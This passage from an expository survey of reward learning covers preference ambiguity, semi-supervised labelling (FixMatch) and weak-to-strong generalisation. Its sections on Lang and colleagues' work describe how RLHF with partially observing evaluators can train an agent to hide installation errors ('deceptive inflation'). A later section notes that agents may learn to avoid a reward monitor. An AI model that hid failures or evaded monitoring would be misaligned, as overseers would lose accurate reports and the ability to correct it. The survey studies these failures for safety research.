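Demonstrations from both before and after the repair would narrow the possibilities, since a reward function would have to explain the behaviour under both sets of odds. More generally, Skalse and colleagues showed that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each source distinguishes between reward functions that the other does not. But they recommend gathering feedback across several environments, because most sources seem to have similar ambiguities in a fixed one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and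 Singh, 2017) studies an agent that does this as it performs one task after another for a person. Whenever the agent surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, they demonstrate what they wanted.

### The exit example

Researchers often collect feedback as comparisons between two short clips, usually of the same length. Knox and colleagues showed that using equal lengths leaves a harmful ambiguity in any task that can end early.

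Suppose an agent walks around a maze until it leaves through an exit worth 10 points. It needs at least 3 steps to get there, and it must leave by step 20. One reward function also subtracts 1 point for each step, and another adds 1 point for each step.

| Agent leaves at | Return if steps cost 1 | Return if steps earn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Step 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 + 20 = 30 |

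An agent that maximises its return hurries to the exit if it loses a point for each step, and lingers until the last moment if it earns one. No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can reveal which of these rewards is intended. In a comparison of two five-step clips, earning a point per step instead of losing one adds 10 points to each clip, so the difference between them stays the same. The person's choices, including mistakes, therefore have the same probabilities under both rewards, even if one of the clips shows the agent leaving.

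Comparing two complete episodes would distinguish someone who assigns each step a negative value, and so prefers leaving at step 3, from someone who assigns each step a positive value and prefers leaving at step 20. The last row of the table also has so little ambiguity because it allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, including one between a single step and no steps.

Researchers often avoid the problem by making every episode the same length, so that the extra 2 points per step add the same total to every return and cannot affect which policy is best. Knox and colleagues think the ambiguity may partly explain why this practice is so common. In their grid-world tasks, where episodes could end early, the standard method failed catastrophically unless they added a stopgap.

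Their more fundamental proposal concerns what people judge when they compare clips. The standard model assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge the decisions instead, and they measure this with regret:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the best expected return available from the state at step $t$ of clip $\sigma$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the best expected return after the agent takes action $a_t$ in that state. In one example, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards favours the first clip, because only the scrape has been penalised. Regret favours the second, as most people probably would.

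In the maze, leaving at step 3 has zero regret if steps lose points and high regret if they earn points, so comparisons based on regret can distinguish the two reward functions. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Only clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, the lowest possible, so the clips that people rank highest show which actions are optimal.

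The proof assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less plausible for tasks they do not understand. Still, in a simulated delivery task with crowd workers, regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, and it led to policies that matched their preferences better.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Every result so far assumes that the learning system knows how a person's reward function leads to their feedback. People make systematic errors that no simple formula describes, which may be a reason to learn this relationship too. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both the relationship and the reward function.

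They describe a person with a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and $p$ is a planner, a function that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. The pair explains the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any reward function, some planner makes this true, namely one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

A man who eats biscuits late every night may want to lose weight but have little self-control. He may want biscuits and plan perfectly, or hate biscuits and always do what he hates most. He may also want nothing and eat by reflex. All four explanations predict the same behaviour, and observing him in more situations would not distinguish them, because each can match whatever he does.

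Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the man's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The absurd explanations are among the simplest because they add only a few lines of code to that description. One such explanation is that the man earns 1 point for doing exactly what he does and 0 otherwise, and always picks the action with the most points.

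Simplicity cannot even tell a goal from its opposite. Define a reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so the pair $(-p, -R)$ explains the behaviour as well as $(p, R)$ does, and its program needs only two extra minus signs. A man who wants to lose weight and lacks self-control is about as simple as a man who wants to gain weight and has a planner that works against his wishes.

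An agent acting on the man's behalf could incur a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Without assumptions about the planner, they cannot rule out that reward function.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they note that a sensible explanation must give the size of every bias. For example, it must specify why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, about what counts as rational.

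One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. The theorem is false in a language designed to express the sensible explanation as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, since designing a language with that symbol would require already knowing the sensible explanation.

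The argument about opposites does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that a general preference for simplicity cannot be relied on to find people's goals. It does not rule out using more specific assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They note that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

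The same difficulty arises when reviewers rate the support replies. If a reviewer marks a confident but wrong reply as good, the company cannot tell from the mark whether the reviewer values confidence, or values accuracy but could not check the facts.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the evaluators cannot see everything. RLHF trains an agent on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. In the paper's setup, the agent sees everything, but the evaluators see only observations, such as a log file. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluators saw everything too. User ratings of chatbots, covered in a later section, have the same limitation when the user cannot see what the chatbot read or did.

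An evaluator who sees observation $o$ believes that each possible course of events $s$ happened with probability $B(s \mid o)$. The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ contains these probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each course of events, and the vector $G$ lists the true return of each course of events. Then $\mathbf{B}G$ lists the return that the evaluator expects on seeing each observation. The evaluator's choices depend on these expected returns through the same formula as for noisy comparisons, and ordinary RLHF treats the expected returns as if they were the true ones.

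One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, with a return of 6. A failure with visible errors returns −4, a failure with hidden errors returns −5, and not trying returns 0. Installing openly is best, with an average return of 1 against 0.5 for hiding the errors. But the log is empty both after a hidden failure and when the agent never tried. If the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of meaning hidden failure, they expect a return of −1 from it. Hiding the errors then seems to return (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, more than the 1 from installing openly, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. With these numbers, the incentive disappears only if the evaluator thinks an empty log means hidden failure at least 80% of the time.

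Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The agent makes evaluators overestimate its return by more than an optimal policy would, and gains apparent return. The definition does not require intent. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when an agent sacrifices true return to stop evaluators underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation leaves no message by default and the evaluators suspect that a silent agent did nothing, RLHF may teach the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

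They proved that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF leads to a policy that is not truly optimal and a truly optimal policy does not look best to the evaluators, provided that events fully determine what evaluators see. The proof is short. Write $J$ for a policy's true expected return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its expected return as evaluators judge it, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the average amounts by which they overestimate and underestimate. Then

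$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. This difference can be larger only if overestimates have grown or underestimates have shrunk. The result assumes that evaluators' beliefs stay the same whatever policy the agent learns. Evaluators who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge its average return correctly even without seeing any results.

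Even if the developers know $\mathbf{B}$ and take it into account, some ambiguity can remain, and the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$ describes it. The kernel is the set of changes to the returns that $\mathbf{B}$ maps to zero because they average out in the evaluator's expectation. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, a return of 6 for each gives the same expectation as 106 with hiding and −94 without it. The change of +100 and −100 is therefore in the kernel, and an agent that adopted the altered returns would hide errors whenever it could.

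Only changes that some reward function could produce are a problem, since a return has to be the sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues write $\Gamma$ for the matrix that adds up rewards into returns, and they prove that comparisons identify the returns up to a constant and any element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

In the example with long logs, this overlap contains only zero, so the comparisons are enough to recover the true returns. In the example with hidden errors, it also contains nonzero changes, which, unlike potential shaping, can alter which policy is optimal.

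### Modelling beliefs and choosing robustly

Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounts for evaluators' beliefs, using their two installation tasks and simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. It found the optimal policy in three of four settings, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. In one of those three, the theory still left some ambiguity about the returns, and they attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a case where some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does. They proved that when the returns are unambiguous, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

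In practice, the hard part is knowing what evaluators believe, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms one about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about. Developers could also pay for a few evaluations by people who see everything, or let evaluators question the agent about what happened.

When several reward functions still fit, something has to choose among them or among policies. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits and proceed as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss:

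$$\min_{x} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit all the feedback and $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true one.

In the maze, an agent that picks the wrong reward function loses 17 points. It gets −10 when it could have had 7, or 13 when it could have had 30. If the agent must choose one step at which to leave, the robust choice is step 11 or 12. This is optimal under neither reward function, but the agent loses at most 9 points. The worst-case loss is also useful to the developers because it measures how many points the agent could lose for lack of feedback. A single correct comparison between leaving early and leaving late would reduce it from 9 to 0.

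The robust choice depends on the scale of the rewards. In the reward function where steps earn points, multiplying every number by ten leaves the optimal policies unchanged but moves the robust exit to step 19. Lazzati and Metelli restrict each reward to between 0 and 1, which limits the problem but doesn't determine what scale a person's preferences should have.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences possible under any reward function that fits the feedback, and returns their midpoint. In a small simulated example with six pieces of feedback, the difference could lie anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm's estimate was 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary estimate from that range could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes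 zero, the feedback did not establish which policy was better.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates. In the installation example, if developers ignored the evaluators' limited view, enough comparisons could lead them to exclude the true reward function. A robust choice among the remaining candidates would then still favour hiding the errors.

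## Experiments with a small number of correct labels

Researchers run hidden-label tests because they cannot use worst-case theorems to predict how well a particular network will do with 40 labelled photographs. They usually take a standard data set and remove most of its labels.

### Pseudo-labels and altered copies

In pseudo-labelling, a model learns from the few labelled examples, predicts labels for the rest, and then trains on its most confident predictions as if they were correct. Consistency training alters an input, for instance by shifting a photograph slightly, and trains the model to give the same answer for both versions. Both techniques rely on the cluster and manifold assumptions from the theory of unlabelled data.

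Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined the two. Each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones, and the method treats each unlabelled image as follows:

1. It makes a weakly altered copy by shifting the image a little and, half the time, flipping it left to right. The model gives each class a probability for this copy.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the method ignores the image for this step.
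3. It makes a strongly altered copy with heavy random distortions and trains the model to predict the pseudo-label for it.

Averaged over $N$ unlabelled images, the loss is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\right)\, \mathrm{H}\left(\hat{q}_b,\ p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\right).$$

Here $q_b$ contains the model's probabilities for the weak copy of image $u_b$, $\hat{q}_b$ is the most probable class, $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ is the strong copy and $\tau$ is the threshold of 0.95. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{H}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the pseudo-label for the strong copy. If the model is 97% sure that the weak copy shows a frog but only 40% sure about the strong copy, the loss for that image is about 0.9. It falls to about 0.1 once the model is 90% sure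 about the strong copy. If the model is only 80% sure about the weak copy, the image adds nothing to the loss. The method adds $\ell_u$ to the ordinary loss on the labelled images. Few predictions reach the threshold early in training, so the model learns mostly from true labels during that period.

The main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. With 250 labels, FixMatch got 5% of test images wrong, compared with 50% for pseudo-labelling alone and 54% for a simple consistency method. With 40 labels, four per class, FixMatch got 11.4% wrong. Two years earlier, *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) had compared older methods on the same network, and the best got 13.1% wrong with 4,000 labels.

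The result depends heavily on the alterations. When Sohn and colleagues used weak alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. They flipped images in every data set except the one of photographed house numbers, presumably because a mirrored digit can look like a different digit. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore gives the model information about the intended concept without labelling any image.

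The support company could likewise write each reply with and without its "I think" and "possibly", and train the model to mark both versions alike, which would rule out "reward confidence". A company that wants confident replies would have to choose other alterations. If no alterations are chosen, pseudo-labelling tends to spread whichever rule the model learned from the 20 marks. A model that had learned to reward confidence would label many confident but wrong replies as good and then train on those labels.

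Later methods mostly kept the FixMatch recipe and varied the threshold, for example by letting it differ between classes. People with few labels now usually start from a network already trained on a much larger collection. Oliver and colleagues found early evidence for this approach when they trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Its error of 12.1% was lower than that of every semi-supervised method they tried. When they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes, the error rose only to 12.9%. The same approach failed on house numbers, which have little in common with ImageNet photographs.

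### Unlabelled images from other classes

When researchers create a test by deleting labels from CIFAR-10, every unlabelled image still belongs to one of the ten classes. But unlabelled data gathered for a real task may include examples that belong to none of the target classes. Oliver and colleagues give the example of someone who has a few photographs of each of ten people and adds a large collection of strangers' faces.

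Oliver and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch between labelled and unlabelled classes by training networks to tell apart the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels for each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and they varied how many of the four were animals rather than vehicles. All the semi-supervised methods performed worse as the mismatch grew, and mismatched images could make a network worse than one trained without unlabelled images. They did not readjust the methods' settings for this experiment, so careful tuning might reduce the harm.

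The damage probably occurs because the network can only answer with one of six animals. It has to call a truck a frog or a horse, and pseudo-labelling then trains the network on that answer if it is confident enough. The support company's archive could easily contain order confirmations and out-of-office messages, to which the labels "good reply" and "bad reply" don't apply.

Some mismatch between the labelled and unlabelled images is tolerable. Sohn and colleagues also tested FixMatch on STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled images, some of them from outside its ten classes. With 1,000 labels, the error was about 5%.

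Oliver and colleagues also found that unlabelled data help less than earlier papers suggested. They gave every method, including training on the labels alone, 1,000 attempts at finding good settings. One earlier paper had reported that a consistency method cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 12%. In Oliver and colleagues' comparison, the same method cut it only from 20% to 16%. The gain was smaller largely because the network trained only on labels did much better than in the earlier paper.

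### Three ways to treat an episode with no reward

In reinforcement learning, the missing label is usually a reward. Suppose the support company trains an agent on past conversations, and reviewers have scored only some of them, from −4 (terrible) to 0 (perfect). The company can drop the unscored conversations, count them as zero, or predict their scores.

Counting unscored conversations as zero can go badly wrong. Suppose reviewers score every conversation that an assistant passes on to a colleague and none that it closes at once. The scored conversations average −2. If each unscored one counts as zero, closing a conversation at once looks better than passing it on, so the agent learns to close every conversation at once and is never reviewed.

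If the reviewers make exactly the same judgements on a scale from 0 to 4, the scored conversations average 2 and the unscored ones still count as zero, so the agent learns to pass everything on. A choice of scale that makes no difference to the reviewers therefore reverses what the agent learns.

The problem arises because the chance that a conversation is scored depends on what the assistant does. If reviewers scored a random tenth of all conversations, counting the rest as zero would multiply every behaviour's average by 0.1. Behaviours with true averages of −1 and −3 would appear to average −0.1 and −0.3, and the better one would still rank higher.

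Dropping the unscored conversations avoids the false perfect record, but it also discards what they show about how customers respond. In the example, it leaves no evidence about closing a conversation immediately.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that counting unlabelled data as zero often works well if zero is the lowest possible reward. On the reviewers' first scale, this would mean giving unscored conversations −4. The agent then treats unlabelled behaviour as bad unless labelled data show otherwise, while still learning from it how the environment works. The error at a given state and action depends on

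$$(1 - f(s,a))\, r(s,a),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the share of the data for that state and action that has a label, and $r(s,a)$ is the true reward, measured from the lowest possible one. There is no error where every example has a label or where the true reward really is the lowest.

In their theorem, the sampling error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while this bias grows only in proportion to the length. In long tasks, a large unlabelled set can therefore reduce the sampling error by more than the bias it adds. In simulated walking, navigation and object-handling tasks, the method outperformed more elaborate methods that learned a reward model. Yu and colleagues expect it to do poorly when the unlabelled set is not much larger than the labelled one, and they suggest giving more weight to the unlabelled data that look most useful.

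In some experiments the missing labels are actions. In *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2022) trained a model to infer which action led from one state to the next. With actions recorded for only 10% of the data, some algorithms performed as well as versions trained on all the actions. But the unlabelled data still included every reward. Physics rather than human preference largely determines which action moved a robot from one position to another, so the result doesn't show that missing rewards are as easy to fill in.

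### Predicting the missing rewards

Finn and colleagues formalised a setting in which a reward signal is available in only some situations. A robot might have one in a laboratory, for example, but not in people's homes. Their method first trains an agent where the reward is available and records its behaviour. It then treats the recordings as demonstrations and looks for a reward function that explains them. Meanwhile, a second agent practises in the situations without a reward signal and tries to maximise its reward under the current estimate of that function. The method keeps revising the estimate so that the recorded behaviour scores well compared with the second agent's.

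They tested the method on four simulated tasks that were harder or more varied in settings where the reward was missing. The last three columns show how often each agent succeeded across settings with and without the reward.

| Task | Change where the reward is missing | Trials with reward / without | Trained only where reward is visible | With inferred reward | With true reward in the harder settings |
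|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle | Taller obstacle | 250 / 300 | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach a point with an arm | Wider range of arm weights | 200 / 900 | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Reach a point seen in an image | Wider range of targets | 250 / 1,300 | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Jump over a wall | Higher wall | 600 / 1,400 | 56% | 79% | 86% |

A simpler approach fits a reward model directly to the visible rewards and uses it everywhere. It did worse than the inferred reward on the obstacle task (29%), the first arm task (60%) and the wall (73%).

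On two tasks, the agent did better with the inferred reward than with the true one. Finn and colleagues think this is because the inferred reward guided the agent better towards the goal. The success rates therefore depend on how easy a reward is to learn from, as well as on whether it captures the right goal. The method also assumes that the reward function is the same in every setting, which was true by design in these experiments. Each task varied in only one respect.

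Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, asked how much detail the labels need. They used about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles objects, such as putting something into a box or stacking a banana. The true reward was 1 once the task was complete and 0 before that. They compared two kinds of label:

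- **Episode labels** mark a whole episode as a success without saying when the arm succeeded. The researchers used between 181 and 371 of these per task. Their method starts by assuming that every successful episode has a reward of 0 until some fixed moment and 1 afterwards, and that all unlabelled episodes have a reward of 0. It then splits the data in half, trains a reward model on each half, and uses each model to relabel the other half. Splitting the data prevents a model from simply confirming the guesses it learned from.
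- **Step labels** give the reward at every moment of an episode. The researchers used only 16 to 47 labelled episodes per task.

Copying the successful episodes, with no reward model, reached between a third and two thirds of the score of an agent trained on the true rewards. The best methods with episode labels came much closer to that score. Step labels on their own gave mixed results, but they also came close to that score when the reward model was trained on the unlabelled episodes as well, all given a reward of 0. In that case, using eight times as many step labels made little difference.

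The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage of training also mattered. With the same learned reward, one algorithm did reasonably well on all four tasks and another learned nothing useful. The algorithm that worked uses the reward to decide which recorded actions to copy, so it may tolerate errors in the reward better.

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons between clips of one or two seconds and trained the reward model and the agent at the same time. They paid contractors for most of the comparisons. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for an agent to nearly match one that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually learned something but often scored lower than agents with the true reward, and the *Qbert* agent never got past the first level. The comparisons took people between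 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. The results with human comparisons come from a single run on each task, so they are less certain than those with simulated comparisons, which the researchers averaged over several runs.

The timing of the labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. The early clips showed an untrained player, so they gave the reward model little information about good play or the situations an agent reaches as it improves.

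More recent work deals with uncertainty about the predicted reward. *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) predicts missing outcomes, then refits the predictions so that the final estimates remain valid even if the prediction model has the wrong form. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates how uncertain the reward is and accounts for this when filling in missing values. It reports a higher cumulative reward for patients in a study of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. TraPO, covered in a later section, applies semi-supervised reinforcement learning to language models.

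### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

All these methods treat a missing reward as a gap in the data. An agent's own choices can also determine whether it sees a reward, as when the support assistant closes a conversation before any reviewer reads it. Researchers call this setting a monitored Markov decision process. The environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task and the rewards the supervisor would give have not changed.

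Agents that treat a hidden reward as a reward of zero may learn to avoid the monitor. Hidden rewards also cause a less obvious failure in the many agents that explore by assuming that anything unfamiliar is as good as possible until they learn otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a small world with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away, in which the agent sees the value of a coin only after pressing a button. Pressing the button gives a small negative reward, and each step gives a larger negative reward the further the agent is from the large coin. The optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one. Because it can't see the reward, it learns nothing about the coin's value and does the same again. It can find the best behaviour only by first pressing the button, which seems wasteful.

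For some problems, no method of exploration helps. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, the agent can never observe its rewards. In the coin world, the agent could not discover which coin is better if the button never worked.

### Choosing which examples to label

A person with a small labelling budget can often gain more by choosing the right examples than by labelling a few more. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with only ten labels, one per class. With randomly chosen images, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, with a median of 64%. They then chose images using an existing ranking of how typical each image is of its class. The median rose to 78% with the most typical images and fell to 10%, the same as guessing, with the least typical. They did not offer this as a practical method, because the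 ranking came from models trained on all the labels.

Labelling typical examples is useful when a model knows almost nothing about the classes. Once several rules fit the existing labels, it is more useful to label an example on which those rules disagree. The support company could follow Lee and colleagues by training several models on its 20 marks and asking a reviewer to mark the replies on which the models disagree most. If some models have learned to reward accuracy and others to reward confidence, this immediately finds a reply whose mark would help distinguish the two rules.

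However, hedging words are easier to detect than factual errors, so every model might learn to reward confidence. The models would then agree about most of the 294 disputed replies, and the method would use its questions on borderline cases, such as a reply with a single "possibly". Ten replies chosen at random would include at least one disputed reply 97% of the time. The company should therefore use some of its questions on random replies, even if its models seem to agree.

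Christiano and colleagues used disagreement in this way. They trained three reward models, generated about ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the answer. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* also describes choosing the query with the greatest expected information gain as an important research challenge.

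Unlike disagreement, information gain accounts for how reliable the reviewer is. If the two rules are equally likely and the reviewer never makes mistakes, a mark on a disputed reply provides one bit of information, which is enough to determine which rule is correct. If the reviewer makes random mistakes one time in ten, the mark provides about 0.53 bits. If the reviewer cannot check the facts and has to guess, it provides none. The models would still disagree about that reply, so a method based only on disagreement could keep selecting it for review.

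Labels chosen this way do not show how well a model does overall. A model that gets half of the disputed replies and all of the others right would score 50% on these labels but 85% on the whole archive. The company needs a separate random sample to measure overall accuracy.

### Labels that the totals leave out

Experiments of this kind often use more labels than the headline number. In a standard test on the house-number photographs, many researchers train on 1,000 labels but use another 7,000 or so to choose their method's settings. Oliver and colleagues point out that anyone who had those extra labels in practice would train on them. They calculated that estimating a model's error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples. The methods they compared often differed by only about one point. By the same formula, an estimate within ten points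 takes 185 examples, far more than the support company's 20 marks.

The robot-arm experiments have a similar problem. Konyushkova and colleagues trained on step labels for 16 to 47 episodes per task, but chose between reward models using labels on another 59 to 101 episodes. In total, each task used between 95 and 117 labelled episodes, which is still a small share of about 8,000 episodes but at least twice the number used for training.

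An agent can also get unintended information about the goal without any labels. Many simulated robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, which shows the agent that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings so that the agents had to learn the goal from people's comparisons.

Even when every label is counted, the totals apply only to labels like those in the experiments. Researchers who delete labels from a complete set usually keep a random or balanced selection, so the remaining labels are a fair sample of the task. Oliver and colleagues recommend semi-supervised learning mainly when the labelled examples are a random sample of the unlabelled pool. The support company's 20 marks came from cases that supervisors remembered, so a good result with 40 random labels on CIFAR-10 is no reason to expect those 20 to be enough. The image labels were also nearly all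 correct, so these experiments cannot show how many marks the company needs if its reviewers mistake confidence for accuracy.

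## Experiments with weak or easy labels

The support company's reviewers may be unable to check the facts in a long refund dispute, however much the company pays them. The company could accept labels from a supervisor who is often wrong, or it could collect correct labels on replies that anyone can check, such as those about opening hours, and hope that the model applies the same standard to disputes. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a model outperforms the less able supervisor who labelled its training data. Easy-to-hard generalisation occurs when what a model learns from easy examples carries over to hard ones.

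In either case the company relies on elicitation, which means getting a pretrained model to use a concept or skill it already has. A model that can write a correct answer to a refund dispute may also be able to recognise one. If so, the labels only have to elicit that ability.

### The weak-to-strong design

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

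1. They trained a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data.
2. The weak supervisor predicted labels for the other half, mistakes included.
3. They trained a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on these weak labels.
4. They trained the same large model on correct labels instead, to find a ceiling for the student's score.

For the student, this is a hidden-label test. All the models were relatives of GPT-4, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

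$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0%.

The experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the pattern across tasks is more useful than the exact scores.

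| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An added confidence term |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the student was only a little larger | Training a chain of models, each on labels from the next smaller one |
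| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra next-word training on the replies, without the preferences |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, even though plain training rewards the student for copying. But results were poorest in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers convey what they want. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people unless researchers improved it.

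The measure can also overstate how well a method works, because it ignores what the student could do without any labels. Suppose the student in the example above would have scored 80% without training on the weak labels. It would still have recovered 50% of the gap, even though the training made it worse. In the chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no further training.

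Students that train for too long start to learn their supervisor's mistakes. On the reward-modelling task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that point requires correct labels, which are unavailable in the situation the experiment imitates. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses bounds on the student's error to reach a similar conclusion, that the student must not train too long on the supervisor's labels and that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure.

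### Letting the student disagree

The confidence term rewards the student for holding to its own answer when the supervisor disagrees. For a yes/no question $x$, let $f_w(x)$ be the weak supervisor's probability of "yes", $f(x)$ the student's, and $\hat{f}(x)$ the student's answer after rounding to 0 or 1. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{H}\big(f_w(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{H}\big(\hat{f}(x), f(x)\big),$$

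where $\mathrm{H}$ is the same cross-entropy as in FixMatch. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Minimising this loss is the same as training on a blend of the two targets. If the supervisor gives a reply a 30% chance of being good and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Plain training would have pushed the student down towards 0.3.

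With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained with it also copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. The term did slightly worse than plain training for small students, and in some settings it helped little or did harm.

The method is a form of pseudo-labelling, so it too makes a model more confident in whichever rule it already favours. It also relies on knowing how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues balanced their data sets and set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". The support company would have to estimate the share of good replies from its reviewers' unreliable marks.

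### Training on easy examples

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, kept the labels correct and varied the difficulty of the examples. They tested models only on hard questions and compared training on easy questions, training on hard questions and no training. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, takes the untrained model as its baseline:

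$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}.$$

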